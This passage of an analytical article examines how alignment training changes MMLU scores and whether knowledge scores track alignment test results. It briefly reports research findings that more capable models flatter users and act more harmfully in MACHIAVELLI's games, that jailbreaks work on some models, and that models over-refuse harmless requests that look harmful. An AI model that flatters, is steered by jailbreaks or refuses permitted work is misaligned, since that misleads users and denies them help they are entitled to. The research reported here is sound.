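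Suppose one model leads another by one point on average, and the difference between them varies across subjects with a standard deviation of six points. The lead is then only 0.17 standard deviations, so it is fragile even if it far exceeds the sampling error. Fragile leads were most common among the ten best models, which users are most likely to choose between. The removal check is strict because it removes the subjects that most favour the leader. Even so, more than 30% of leads among the top 20 models were fragile when Oh relaxed any one of the thresholds.

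Comparing a base model with its aligned version avoids some of these problems, because the faulty answer keys and the slant are the same for both. But alignment training can change how well a model uses the answer options, and the alignment data may contain test questions. A gain of a few points after alignment training may therefore not reflect more knowledge.

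## What alignment training does to knowledge scores

Alignment training can change both the knowledge a model stores and how it replies, so a rise or fall in its MMLU score after training can be hard to interpret. Early evidence that the training reduces ability, an effect called the alignment tax, was mixed. More recent work reports losses mainly in reasoning models given safety training.

### How to measure an alignment tax

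*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the tax for reasoning scores, and the same definition works for knowledge scores:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ are the model's parameters before and after alignment training, and J is the score. If Δ is negative, its size is the tax. If a model scores 70% on MMLU before alignment training and 68% afterwards, the tax is 2 percentage points.

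Attributing the whole change in score to alignment training is fair only if the same model is tested before and after training, with the same questions, prompt and marking. Comparing an aligned model with a different base model of similar size does not meet this condition.

When both versions answer the same questions, a tester can also count the answers that changed. Suppose alignment training makes a model miss 900 of MMLU's 14,079 test questions that it used to get right, and get 620 right that it used to miss. The net loss is 280 questions, or 2.0 points. With b answers lost, c gained and n questions, its standard error is

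√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This comes to 0.28 points, so a loss of 2.0 points is very unlikely to be sampling error. If the model had lost 760 answers and gained 760, Δ would be zero, even though about one answer in nine had changed between right and wrong. Lucky guesses would account for some of these changes, but an unchanged total does not mean that the model retained every fact.

Some researchers use "tax" more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a safety method as well as any loss of ability, since developers are less likely to adopt a method that has either drawback. Implementing early alignment training took relatively little computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that the two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself.

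### Early evidence, 2021 to 2023

Askell and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that modest alignment interventions did not harm large models. InstructGPT was the first well-known example of an alignment tax. After preference training, it scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), and French-to-English translation.

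Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by continuing to train on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The model then maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E stands for an average. In the first part, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The weight β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. In the second part, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much still predicting such text well adds to the total.

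With the pretraining text mixed in, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The researchers found a value of γ, the weight on the pretraining text, that reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP while barely lowering the reward. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on those two tests.

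None of these four tests mainly measures stored knowledge. SQuAD and DROP supply a passage with the needed information, so a lower score could reflect worse reading or a different style of answer. If the expected answer is "1648", a model that answers in a full sentence can lose marks for the extra words. InstructGPT's lower scores are therefore good evidence that alignment training weakened some abilities, but weak evidence that the model forgot facts.

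*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more direct evidence, because MMLU was one of its seven tests. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared plain and preference-trained models of several sizes. Small models scored much worse after preference training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt contained no solved examples, and scored about the same when it did.

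This pattern suggests that the larger models had learned to answer in the expected form, which solved examples also teach. A coding result supports this reading. Preference training raised the larger models' HumanEval scores, but a base code model with a suitable prompt scored slightly higher. If a prompt can produce the same gain, the models probably had the ability before preference training.

The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA. It asks trivia questions without answer options, so it is the closest of the seven to a test of pure recall. The exception could have a cause other than recall, such as the wording of the answers, but it is still a reason not to treat an average over several tests as a measure of memory.

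The small models' scores may also have fallen because of how the human feedback was collected. Bai and colleagues point out that they used 52-billion-parameter models to collect it, so the smaller models were learning from conversations unlike those they would have produced themselves.

Not all later models followed the pattern Anthropic found. In comparisons by Lyu and colleagues, the two smaller Llama 2 models scored higher on MMLU after alignment training, while the 70-billion-parameter model lost a few points. The Llama 2 models differed from Anthropic's in training data and alignment procedure, so Anthropic's result is better read as a finding about one family of models than as a general rule about size.

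OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams before and after preference training. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The table shows nine of the exams.

| Exam | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
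| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 |
| Advanced Placement biology | 98.3% | 96.7% | −1.6 |
| SAT reading | 92.3% | 90.4% | −1.9 |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| Advanced Placement art history | 72.5% | 66.2% | −6.3 |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |

OpenAI concluded that the training did not substantially alter the base model's ability. The average supports this, but the changes on individual exams are hard to interpret. GPT-4 gained ten points on one mathematics exam and lost five on another, although the two cover similar material. The quantitative exam's percentages are consistent with a 40-question test, where ten points is four questions, so much of the variation may be chance.

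The comparison also leaves out the exams' free-response questions. OpenAI considered these hard to compare fairly, because its way of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

### Safety training and reasoning models

By 2026, much of the research on the alignment tax concerned reasoning models. Developers often train them on examples in which another model or a person reasons about a dangerous request and then answers it safely. *SAVeR²* and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both address the problem that this training can make a model worse at reasoning in general.

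The second of these papers attributes the damage to the source of the safety examples. Text from another source differs from what the model would write, so training the model to imitate it may change more than how the model handles dangerous requests. The paper proposes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output before training on them.

On two safety datasets, DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, the rewriting improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without making the models less safe. Because the comparison is not with the original model, these gains don't estimate the tax, but they do show that the choice of examples had a large effect. Reasoning also tended to decline more when the examples differed more from the model's own text, which fits the explanation Bai and colleagues suggested for their small models.

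As few as ten examples were enough to train a model to refuse effectively. The paper suggests that safety training may mostly activate something the model has already learned. If so, a large loss of reasoning ability comes from how developers train for safety and can be avoided. But refusing obviously dangerous requests is an easy part of being harmless, and ten examples may not be enough for the harder parts.

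*SAVeR²* first trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then on prompts of moderate difficulty with rewards that a program can verify. It is also meant to improve safety without reducing the model's other abilities.

A model that reasons less well after safety training could keep most of its MMLU score, because written reasoning matters far less on MMLU than on MMLU-Pro, as GPT-4o's results showed. Developers worried about weaker reasoning should add MMLU-Pro or a mathematics test to the comparison.

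Some developers include alignment data in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic data to the usual training text, and reports a marginal effect on general abilities. This approach makes the alignment tax harder to measure because there is no earlier version of the model without the alignment data. A fair comparison requires training a second model on the same text without the synthetic data, which would be very expensive for a large model.

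Another option is to align a model without changing its parameters. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that fine-tuning may overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, and review methods that don't use it. One of these, URIAL, aligns a base model with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and three example exchanges. They report that URIAL performs about as well as fine-tuning.

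A prompt cannot erase the facts stored in a model, so if a model scores lower with an alignment prompt than without it, the prompt must have changed how the model uses or expresses those facts. Fine-tuning could have the same effect, so a lower score after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model has lost any facts.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, concludes that trade-offs between safety and ability depend on how researchers train and test the model. It recommends measuring safety, preferences and ability together instead of assuming a loss. The evidence from 2021 to 2026 supports this advice, with changes ranging from clear losses to modest gains.

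### KoLA's correlations with model size

Yu and colleagues suggest that tuning may have harmed memorization, because larger models ranked higher on KoLA's memorization level less consistently when they were tuned. The rank correlation between size and performance at that level was 0.79 among untuned models and 0.34 among tuned ones. For applying knowledge, the correlation was 0.02 among untuned models and 0.53 among tuned ones, which they take as a sign that alignment brings out the higher-level abilities of large models.

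A correlation between model size and scores does not show whether tuning raised or lowered the scores, because tuning can weaken the correlation just by helping some models more than others. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 10, 20 and 30 on recall, a perfect correlation of 1. If tuning raises their scores to 40, 30 and 35, every model has improved, but the correlation falls to −0.5.

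In KoLA, FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters, ranked fourth on memorization, while Vicuna, with 13 billion, ranked 26th. Different developers had tuned the two models on different data, which could easily matter more than a difference of 2 billion parameters.

The figure of 0.79 is also hard to reproduce. The table compares the reported correlations with those I calculated from the ranks and sizes that Yu and colleagues published for the second season. I gave tied sizes their average rank.

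| Models | Memorization | Applying |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, as reported | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Eight untuned models | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| The same without the largest GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Tuned, as reported | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Eighteen tuned models with a listed size | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The eight untuned models are GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM, LLaMA, GLM, UL2 and the two versions of GPT-3. It is unclear which models Yu and colleagues included. Leaving out the largest GPT-3 gives figures close to theirs at both levels, so they may have excluded it, though for no obvious reason.

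The result for memorization depends on that one model. Without it, the correlation with size falls from 0.76 in untuned models to 0.43 in tuned ones, as the alignment-tax explanation requires. With it, the correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.43. The correlation for applying knowledge rises either way, though by less than reported.

The untuned models' ranks are unreliable because nearly all of their scores were close to zero. On facts about frequently mentioned entities, their F1 ranged from 0.4% to 5.1%, and only LLaMA had any recorded exact matches. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.9%, but it had scored 43.9% on MMLU, so KoLA's format surely hid some of its knowledge.

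A better test of the alignment tax is to compare tuned and untuned models of the same family and size. KoLA includes three such pairs. The table gives the F1 scores for each pair, with the untuned model first.

| Pair | Frequently mentioned entities | Rarely mentioned entities | New facts, second season |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and ChatGLM, 130 billion | 2.8%, 10.9% | 4.4%, 20.3% | 3.3%, 10.0% |
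| UL2 and FLAN-UL2, 20 billion | 5.1%, 18.5% | 5.9%, 13.2% | 1.3%, 7.2% |
| GPT-J and GPT-JT, 6 billion | 2.3%, 1.8% | 1.2%, 1.3% | 0.8%, 1.3% |

ChatGLM and FLAN-UL2 scored far higher than their untuned counterparts on all three memorization tasks, and GPT-JT scored about the same as GPT-J. Tuning does not appear to have reduced these models' recall of facts. The higher scores do not show that it added facts, however, since the tuned models may just have been better at giving a short answer in the required form.

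ChatGLM did worse than GLM on some other tasks. When asked to find and classify the names in a sentence, GLM had an F1 of 8.8%, whereas ChatGLM gave no usable answers. On questions that combine a text with outside knowledge, GLM scored 28.5% and ChatGLM 20.3%. These could be real losses, but answers in the wrong format would lower the scores in the same way. KoLA therefore gives little support to the claim that alignment harms memorization, though it does not rule it out.

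### Imitation models

Human preference for a model's answers can also change a great deal while its knowledge scores barely change. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT, an inexpensive way to give a model the style of a good assistant. They varied the amount of this data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

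The resulting models followed instructions much better than their base models, and crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests including MMLU, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. Adding general imitation data did not help, but using a larger base model did.

The researchers concluded that the models had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Raters without specialist knowledge can miss errors in a confident, well-organised answer. Here, the weakness showed up in the knowledge tests but not in the human ratings.

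The crowd workers were partly right, however, because an assistant that answers the question clearly is more useful than a base model that continues the text, even if both know the same facts. Someone who looked only at MMLU scores would have concluded that the fine-tuning did almost nothing.

This result fits what *EvalSafetyGap* calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, that training after pretraining changes a model's visible behaviour more easily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. Some studies have also traced refusals to particular model components. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this evidence comes from selected models and does not show that alignment training affects only style. The losses in reasoning models support this caution.

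### What an unchanged MMLU score shows

Pan and colleagues list MMLU among the tests that measure how much general ability a model retains after alignment. If the score stays the same under identical conditions, the model can probably still answer academic multiple-choice questions about as well as before. An unchanged score rules out a serious, broad loss of knowledge, although a large loss in one small subject could barely affect the average. The model's calibration could also have worsened without changing its accuracy.

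An unchanged score is very weak evidence about whether alignment training succeeded, because scores are likely to stay the same whether it succeeded or failed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the training has made a model helpful, honest and harmless. If MMLU had a 90% chance of staying the same in both cases, an unchanged score should leave the developer's estimate at 70%. If that chance were 90% after successful training and 80% after failed training, the estimate should rise only to about 72%.

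These probabilities are invented, but the real ones are probably not far apart, since training that has too little effect also leaves knowledge intact. A lower score would not show that alignment had failed either, because a model can become both safer and less knowledgeable.

For this reason, *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reports usefulness and safety separately. The toolkit compares ways of keeping an aligned model safe when a customer fine-tunes it, which can weaken its refusals even if the customer's data are harmless. It measures usefulness with MMLU and MT-Bench, an open-ended test of conversation, and safety with two collections of harmful requests.

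Neither a safety score nor a knowledge score is enough on its own. One of the toolkit's safety measures counts an attack as successful whenever the reply lacks a refusal phrase, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get a perfect score. MMLU could expose such a model only if the tester marked its written answers, because letter scoring hides refusals.

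## Do knowledge scores rise and fall with alignment scores across models?

Testing a model before and after alignment training shows how the training changed it, but someone choosing between finished assistants wants to know whether models that score higher on MMLU also tend to be better aligned.

Researchers have ranked dozens of models on both knowledge and alignment tests and compared the rankings. The rankings agree fairly well when the alignment test measures user preference or uses multiple-choice questions to measure truthfulness. They agree much less when it measures refusal of dangerous requests, and on some tests of conduct the more capable models do worse.

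### One ability score from twelve tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the best-known study of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, was one of them. Their main analysis covers 26 open chat models with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, and it has five steps:

1. They put the models' scores on twelve ability tests in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
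2. They standardised every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, much as KoLA's z-scores do, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the weighted sums of the models' scores differ from one another as much as possible.
4. They used the weighted sum as each model's ability score.
5. They scored the same models on a safety test, arranged so that higher always meant safer, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

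A model's ability score is Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is its standardised result on test j and the squares of the weights wⱼ add up to 1. With only two tests, positively correlated, each weight would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model 1.0 standard deviation above average on one test and 0.6 above on the other would score 1.6/√2, or about 1.13. The published scores, which use all twelve tests, range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

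MMLU is one of the twelve tests. The others cover medical exam questions, school science, mathematics, logic, common sense and predicting missing words. MMLU's rank correlation with the ability score was 0.83 among chat models and 0.93 among 27 base models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because MMLU contributes to the score.

### The general ability factor

The first principal component, the general ability factor, accounted for 70.8% of the variance in standardised scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If the twelve tests were unrelated, each component would account for about a twelfth of the variance, or 8%, apart from chance patterns in a small sample.

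The 70.8% is largely another way of stating how strongly the tests correlate with one another. If b tests all correlate equally at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (b − 1)r)/b

Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between pairs of ability tests. If all twelve tests were correlated equally at that level, the first principal component would explain 70.2% of the variance, almost exactly the share they found.

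*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) broadly agrees with the study of twelve ability tests, although its headline figure looks lower. It compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks and finds an average agreement of only 0.52, which it calls modest at best. That figure is Kendall's τ, and a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order. For normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.71, slightly higher than the average among the twelve ability tests. A correlation of around 0.7 is strong evidence of a shared factor, but two benchmarks with that correlation still order about one pair of models in four differently.

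A larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), also supports a shared factor. It analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that current ways of reporting scores underestimate how strongly benchmarks are related. It also reports substantial noise in the scores, so a difference in rank may reflect the evaluation rather than the models.

### Correlations with alignment tests

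The table gives the rank correlation between ability scores and results on several alignment tests. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Test | What earns a higher score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better answers in 80 conversations, graded by a language model | 0.787 | 0.642 |
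| Chatbot Arena | More votes from users comparing two anonymous models | 0.621 | not given |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Picking the truth over a common misconception | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.668 | −0.656 |
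| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage leaves the answer open | −0.373 | 0.308 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Finding the answer that the passage supplies | 0.768 | 0.836 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less preference for US stereotypes | 0.285 | −0.316 |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences between groups in decisions such as loans | 0.332 | 0.141 |

By this measure, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are as closely tied to general ability as most ability tests are to one another. Training compute predicts scores on the two tests about as well as general ability does, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. Where no public compute figure existed, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A developer could therefore raise its scores on both tests just by training a larger model on more text. Presenting that gain as progress on safety would be what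 the paper's title calls safetywashing.

More able chat models did worse on sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognises right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it acts. The negative correlation for MACHIAVELLI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' scores barely varied and a rank correlation ignores the size of differences.

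The three bias tests with low correlations also have the least certain estimates. With 26 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.64 for Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33, and from 0.57 to 0.90 for MT-Bench. These intervals are probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and share much of their training.

The bias results are unstable. In the version of the study published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions was 0.29, compared with −0.37 in the table, while the correlation for ETHICS hardly changed, at 0.80. That version used 22 chat models and 14 ability tests, and it based the principal component on ranks. In it, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations depend on which models and ability tests the researcher chooses.

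The format of an alignment test can matter as much as its subject. On TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.81 when chat models answered multiple-choice questions. It fell to 0.33 when they wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged whether those were true. A model can avoid falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so Ren and colleagues also multiplied the truthfulness score by the share of answers that were informative, which raised the correlation to 0.73. More able models were clearly better at giving answers that were both true and useful, but only slightly better at avoiding falsehoods.

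None of these figures is a correlation with MMLU itself, and MMLU's close relation to the ability score does not settle what its own correlations would be. If MMLU correlates with ability at r₁ and an alignment test correlates with ability at r₂, the correlation between MMLU and the alignment test can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If MMLU correlates at 0.832 and MT-Bench at 0.787 with the same third measure, the correlation between MMLU and MT-Bench could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.00. The true value is probably well inside that range, but someone who wants to use MMLU as a proxy for an alignment test needs to compare the two directly.

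### Resistance to misuse

Correlations also change when developers change how they align models. Ren and colleagues tested models with human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) and found that ability correlated with resistance at −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. More able base models tended to be easier to misuse, presumably because they were better at following the instructions in the prompt. Alignment training weakened that pattern, and a different kind of training could reverse it. The study's correlations between knowledge and safety therefore partly reflect how developers had trained their models by early 2024, the date of the newest models tested.

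More recent evidence comes from *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for working out which abilities each benchmark question depends on. Ai2 applied it to results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning, broadly defined, and ten test safety.

BenchMIRT extends item response theory, the method from educational testing that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. The ordinary version gives each model one ability, whereas the multidimensional version gives it several. With two abilities, a typical formula for the probability of success on a question is

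P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and b reflects the question's difficulty. A hard physics question might have a large a₁ and an a₂ close to zero.

The program found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, even though Ai2 had not labeled the benchmarks by what they were meant to test. MMLU-Pro had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning dimension, the highest of any benchmark, and −0.21 with the safety dimension. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

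The safety scale is almost certainly reversed, so the −0.21 probably doesn't mean that more knowledgeable models are less safe. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks and harmful requests have correlations of −0.84 to −0.91 with this scale, yet Ai2 write that strong performance on such tests went with safety. The only other explanation for the minus signs is that these tests count harmful replies, so that a higher score is worse. That does not fit ToxiGen, a test of toxic language that also has a negative correlation. Models average 92% on it, and Ai2 describe it as fairly saturated, which makes sense only if a high score is good.

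The method can also produce an upside-down scale, which is harmless. Reversing the sign of θ₂ for every model and of a₂ for every question leaves every predicted probability the same, so the program can return either direction. The table therefore reverses the signs published for safety.

| Test | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
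| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful requests and harmless lookalikes) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (lack of dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

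With the sign corrected, models that did better on MMLU-Pro were slightly safer on average. The correlation was very weak, at 0.21. It accounts for about 4% of the variance and did not pass Ai2's threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.01). A high MMLU-Pro score is therefore almost no guide to whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Scores on BBQ and WMDP, which are usually called safety tests, mainly track reasoning ability. To answer a typical BBQ question, a model must keep track of who did what in a passage, so a low score may reflect poor reading instead of prejudice. Models score higher on WMDP when they lack knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and models that know more in general tend to know more of this too. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between WMDP scores and ability, −0.89, using a different method and mostly older models.

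On HarmBench, Ren and colleagues found negative correlations with ability among chat models, from −0.18 for plain requests to −0.43 for the kind of jailbreak that was most effective by this measure. Ai2 found a positive correlation of 0.32. The two studies ran the tests differently, which may explain some of the difference. Ai2 also included models released up to March 2025, and developers may have become better by then at training their more able models to refuse.

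Ai2's safety dimension mostly describes refusal, because most of the ten safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether users like a model's answers or whether the model admits ignorance. Ai2 notes that another set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and that models released since March 2025 might behave differently. More generally, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI benchmark results often depart from the conditions of human testing for which item response theory was designed.

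Safety may not be a single dimension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 with complete results. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

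They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. Performance on the two kinds of test had a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77. If two qualities have a correlation of −0.7 with each other, no third score can have a correlation above √((1 − 0.7)/2), or about 0.39, with both of them. An MMLU score that predicted refusal of harmful requests well would therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats harmless ones. None of the eight benchmarks tested knowledge, so the study cannot show which of the two qualities, if either, MMLU scores correlate with more strongly.

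### MMLU and users' votes

The case for using MMLU as a proxy is strongest for user preference. On Chatbot Arena, the usual source of preference data, users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The platform turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. A vote measures how helpful one user found an answer after a short exchange, not whether the advice was right.

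*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with Arena ratings for English conversations, using a reported nine models. MMLU's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.56. In another sample of models, the correlation was much higher, at 0.85 by rank and 0.77 by Pearson's coefficient.

Chance could explain the whole difference. With nine models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.56 runs from −0.16 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one.

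It is unclear how many models the 0.56 correlation is based on. Without ties, a rank correlation over nine models must be a multiple of 1/60, which allows 0.550 and 0.567 but not the published 0.5636. Ten models can give 0.5636. The published figures for five other existing benchmarks don't fit nine untied models either, but those for Auto-Arena do. Zhao and colleagues probably compared the older benchmarks on whichever models had scores available, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

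The choice of models also made a low correlation more likely. Zhao and colleagues picked the best or latest model from each popular family, and only from the top 30 in the Arena. This left out the weak models, which tend to do badly on MMLU and in users' votes alike and so raise the correlation. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If the correlation across a broad set of models is r, and a narrower set has MMLU scores only u times as widely spread, the expected correlation in the narrower set is

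ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it. If r is 0.85 and u is 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.54. The relation between knowledge and preference would be the same in both sets, but knowledge would vary less in the narrower set and so account for a smaller share of the variation in preference.

Taking only one model from each family also lowers the correlation. Larger models within a family usually know more and win more votes, and their alignment training is similar, so a sample with many sizes of the same model will show a strong correlation. Models from different companies also differ in writing style, answer length and how often they refuse, which all influence users' votes but which MMLU does not measure.

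Two coefficients can differ even within one sample, as 0.85 and 0.77 do. One possible cause is MMLU's ceiling. If MMLU scores level off near the maximum while Arena ratings keep rising, the models can stay in much the same order on both measures, but the relationship is no longer linear. This lowers Pearson's coefficient more than Spearman's.

Scores on open-ended tests correlated more strongly with the votes. Zhao and colleagues report correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for three tests in which a strong model judges written answers, including MT-Bench. The correlation for GPQA, a harder knowledge test than MMLU, was only 0.37. The intervals are wide here too, but we would expect a test that resembles the Arena to predict its results better than an exam does. One of the three, Arena-Hard, takes its questions from Arena users.

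### A high correlation can vanish among the best models

Most buyers choose among a few leading assistants and never consider a model with half a billion parameters, so a correlation across all models can badly mislead them. The ten models in this table are invented.

| Model | MMLU score | MMLU rank | Rank in users' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.1% | 1 | 4 |
| B | 88.8% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 88.5% | 3 | 3 |
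| D | 88.2% | 4 | 5 |
| E | 87.9% | 5 | 2 |
| F | 80% | 6 | 6 |
| G | 72% | 7 | 7 |
| H | 63% | 8 | 8 |
| I | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| J | 35% | 10 | 10 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the rank correlation over all ten models is 1 − 6 × 20/990, or 0.88. All of the differences come from the top five models, and for those five alone the correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/120, or 0. MMLU therefore separates F from J but doesn't help in choosing between A and E.

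Real leading models were already this close on MMLU in 2024. *Safetywashing* covers a wide range of models, so its correlations are a good guide to what happens when a developer moves from a very small model to a large one, but a poor guide to how the best assistants of 2026 differ.

Alignment tests can be saturated too, so a correlation of zero among the top five models can mean either that knowledge no longer matters for the quality the alignment test measures or that one of the two tests no longer distinguishes between the models.

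### Two explanations of a high correlation

If a helpfulness test has a correlation of 0.8 with ability, it may mostly measure ability under another name. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ, and Ren and colleagues suspect it in parts of safety research. Disambiguated BBQ is a clear case. The passage supplies the answer, and the makers of BBQ included these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has presented results on them as a safety measure.

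The other explanation is that ability helps to produce the quality. A model that knows more medicine can give a patient more accurate, and therefore more helpful, advice. In that case the test works as intended, and the correlation reflects a real link between ability and the quality. Ren and colleagues accept that this can happen. They conclude that if a test captures a real safety property and correlates highly with ability, the property will probably improve as models grow, so researchers should work on other problems. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the study, likewise advises focusing on problems that scale does not solve.

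A third factor could also raise both scores. A company that can afford a large training run can usually afford more human feedback and more safety staff. Its models would then be more knowledgeable and better aligned, even if neither quality contributed to the other. The correlation with computing power fits all three explanations equally well.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could train a small and a large base model on the same kind of text, align both in the same way and compare their scores. If the larger model scores higher on the helpfulness test, the cause is ability or size, not the company's alignment budget. The developer would then need an outside measure of helpfulness, such as whether people complete real tasks more successfully with the larger model. If the test score rises but people do no better, the test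 was measuring ability.

The reverse experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes only the alignment training. InstructGPT and the models that imitated ChatGPT come close to this. Users' preference for their answers rose far more than the models' knowledge plausibly could have, so preference depends on more than ability, however strongly the two correlate across models.

Where experiments are too expensive, a partial correlation can help. It estimates how closely a test follows the quality among models of equal ability:

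(r_TQ − r_TA × r_QA)/√((1 − r_TA²)(1 − r_QA²))

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.80 with ability, and quality in real use has a correlation of 0.70 with ability. If the test and quality have a correlation of 0.60, their partial correlation controlling for ability is only 0.09, so the test adds almost no information about quality beyond what an ability score provides. If they have a correlation of 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.68, so the test measures something related to quality besides ability. The test's correlation with ability is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to choose between the two explanations.

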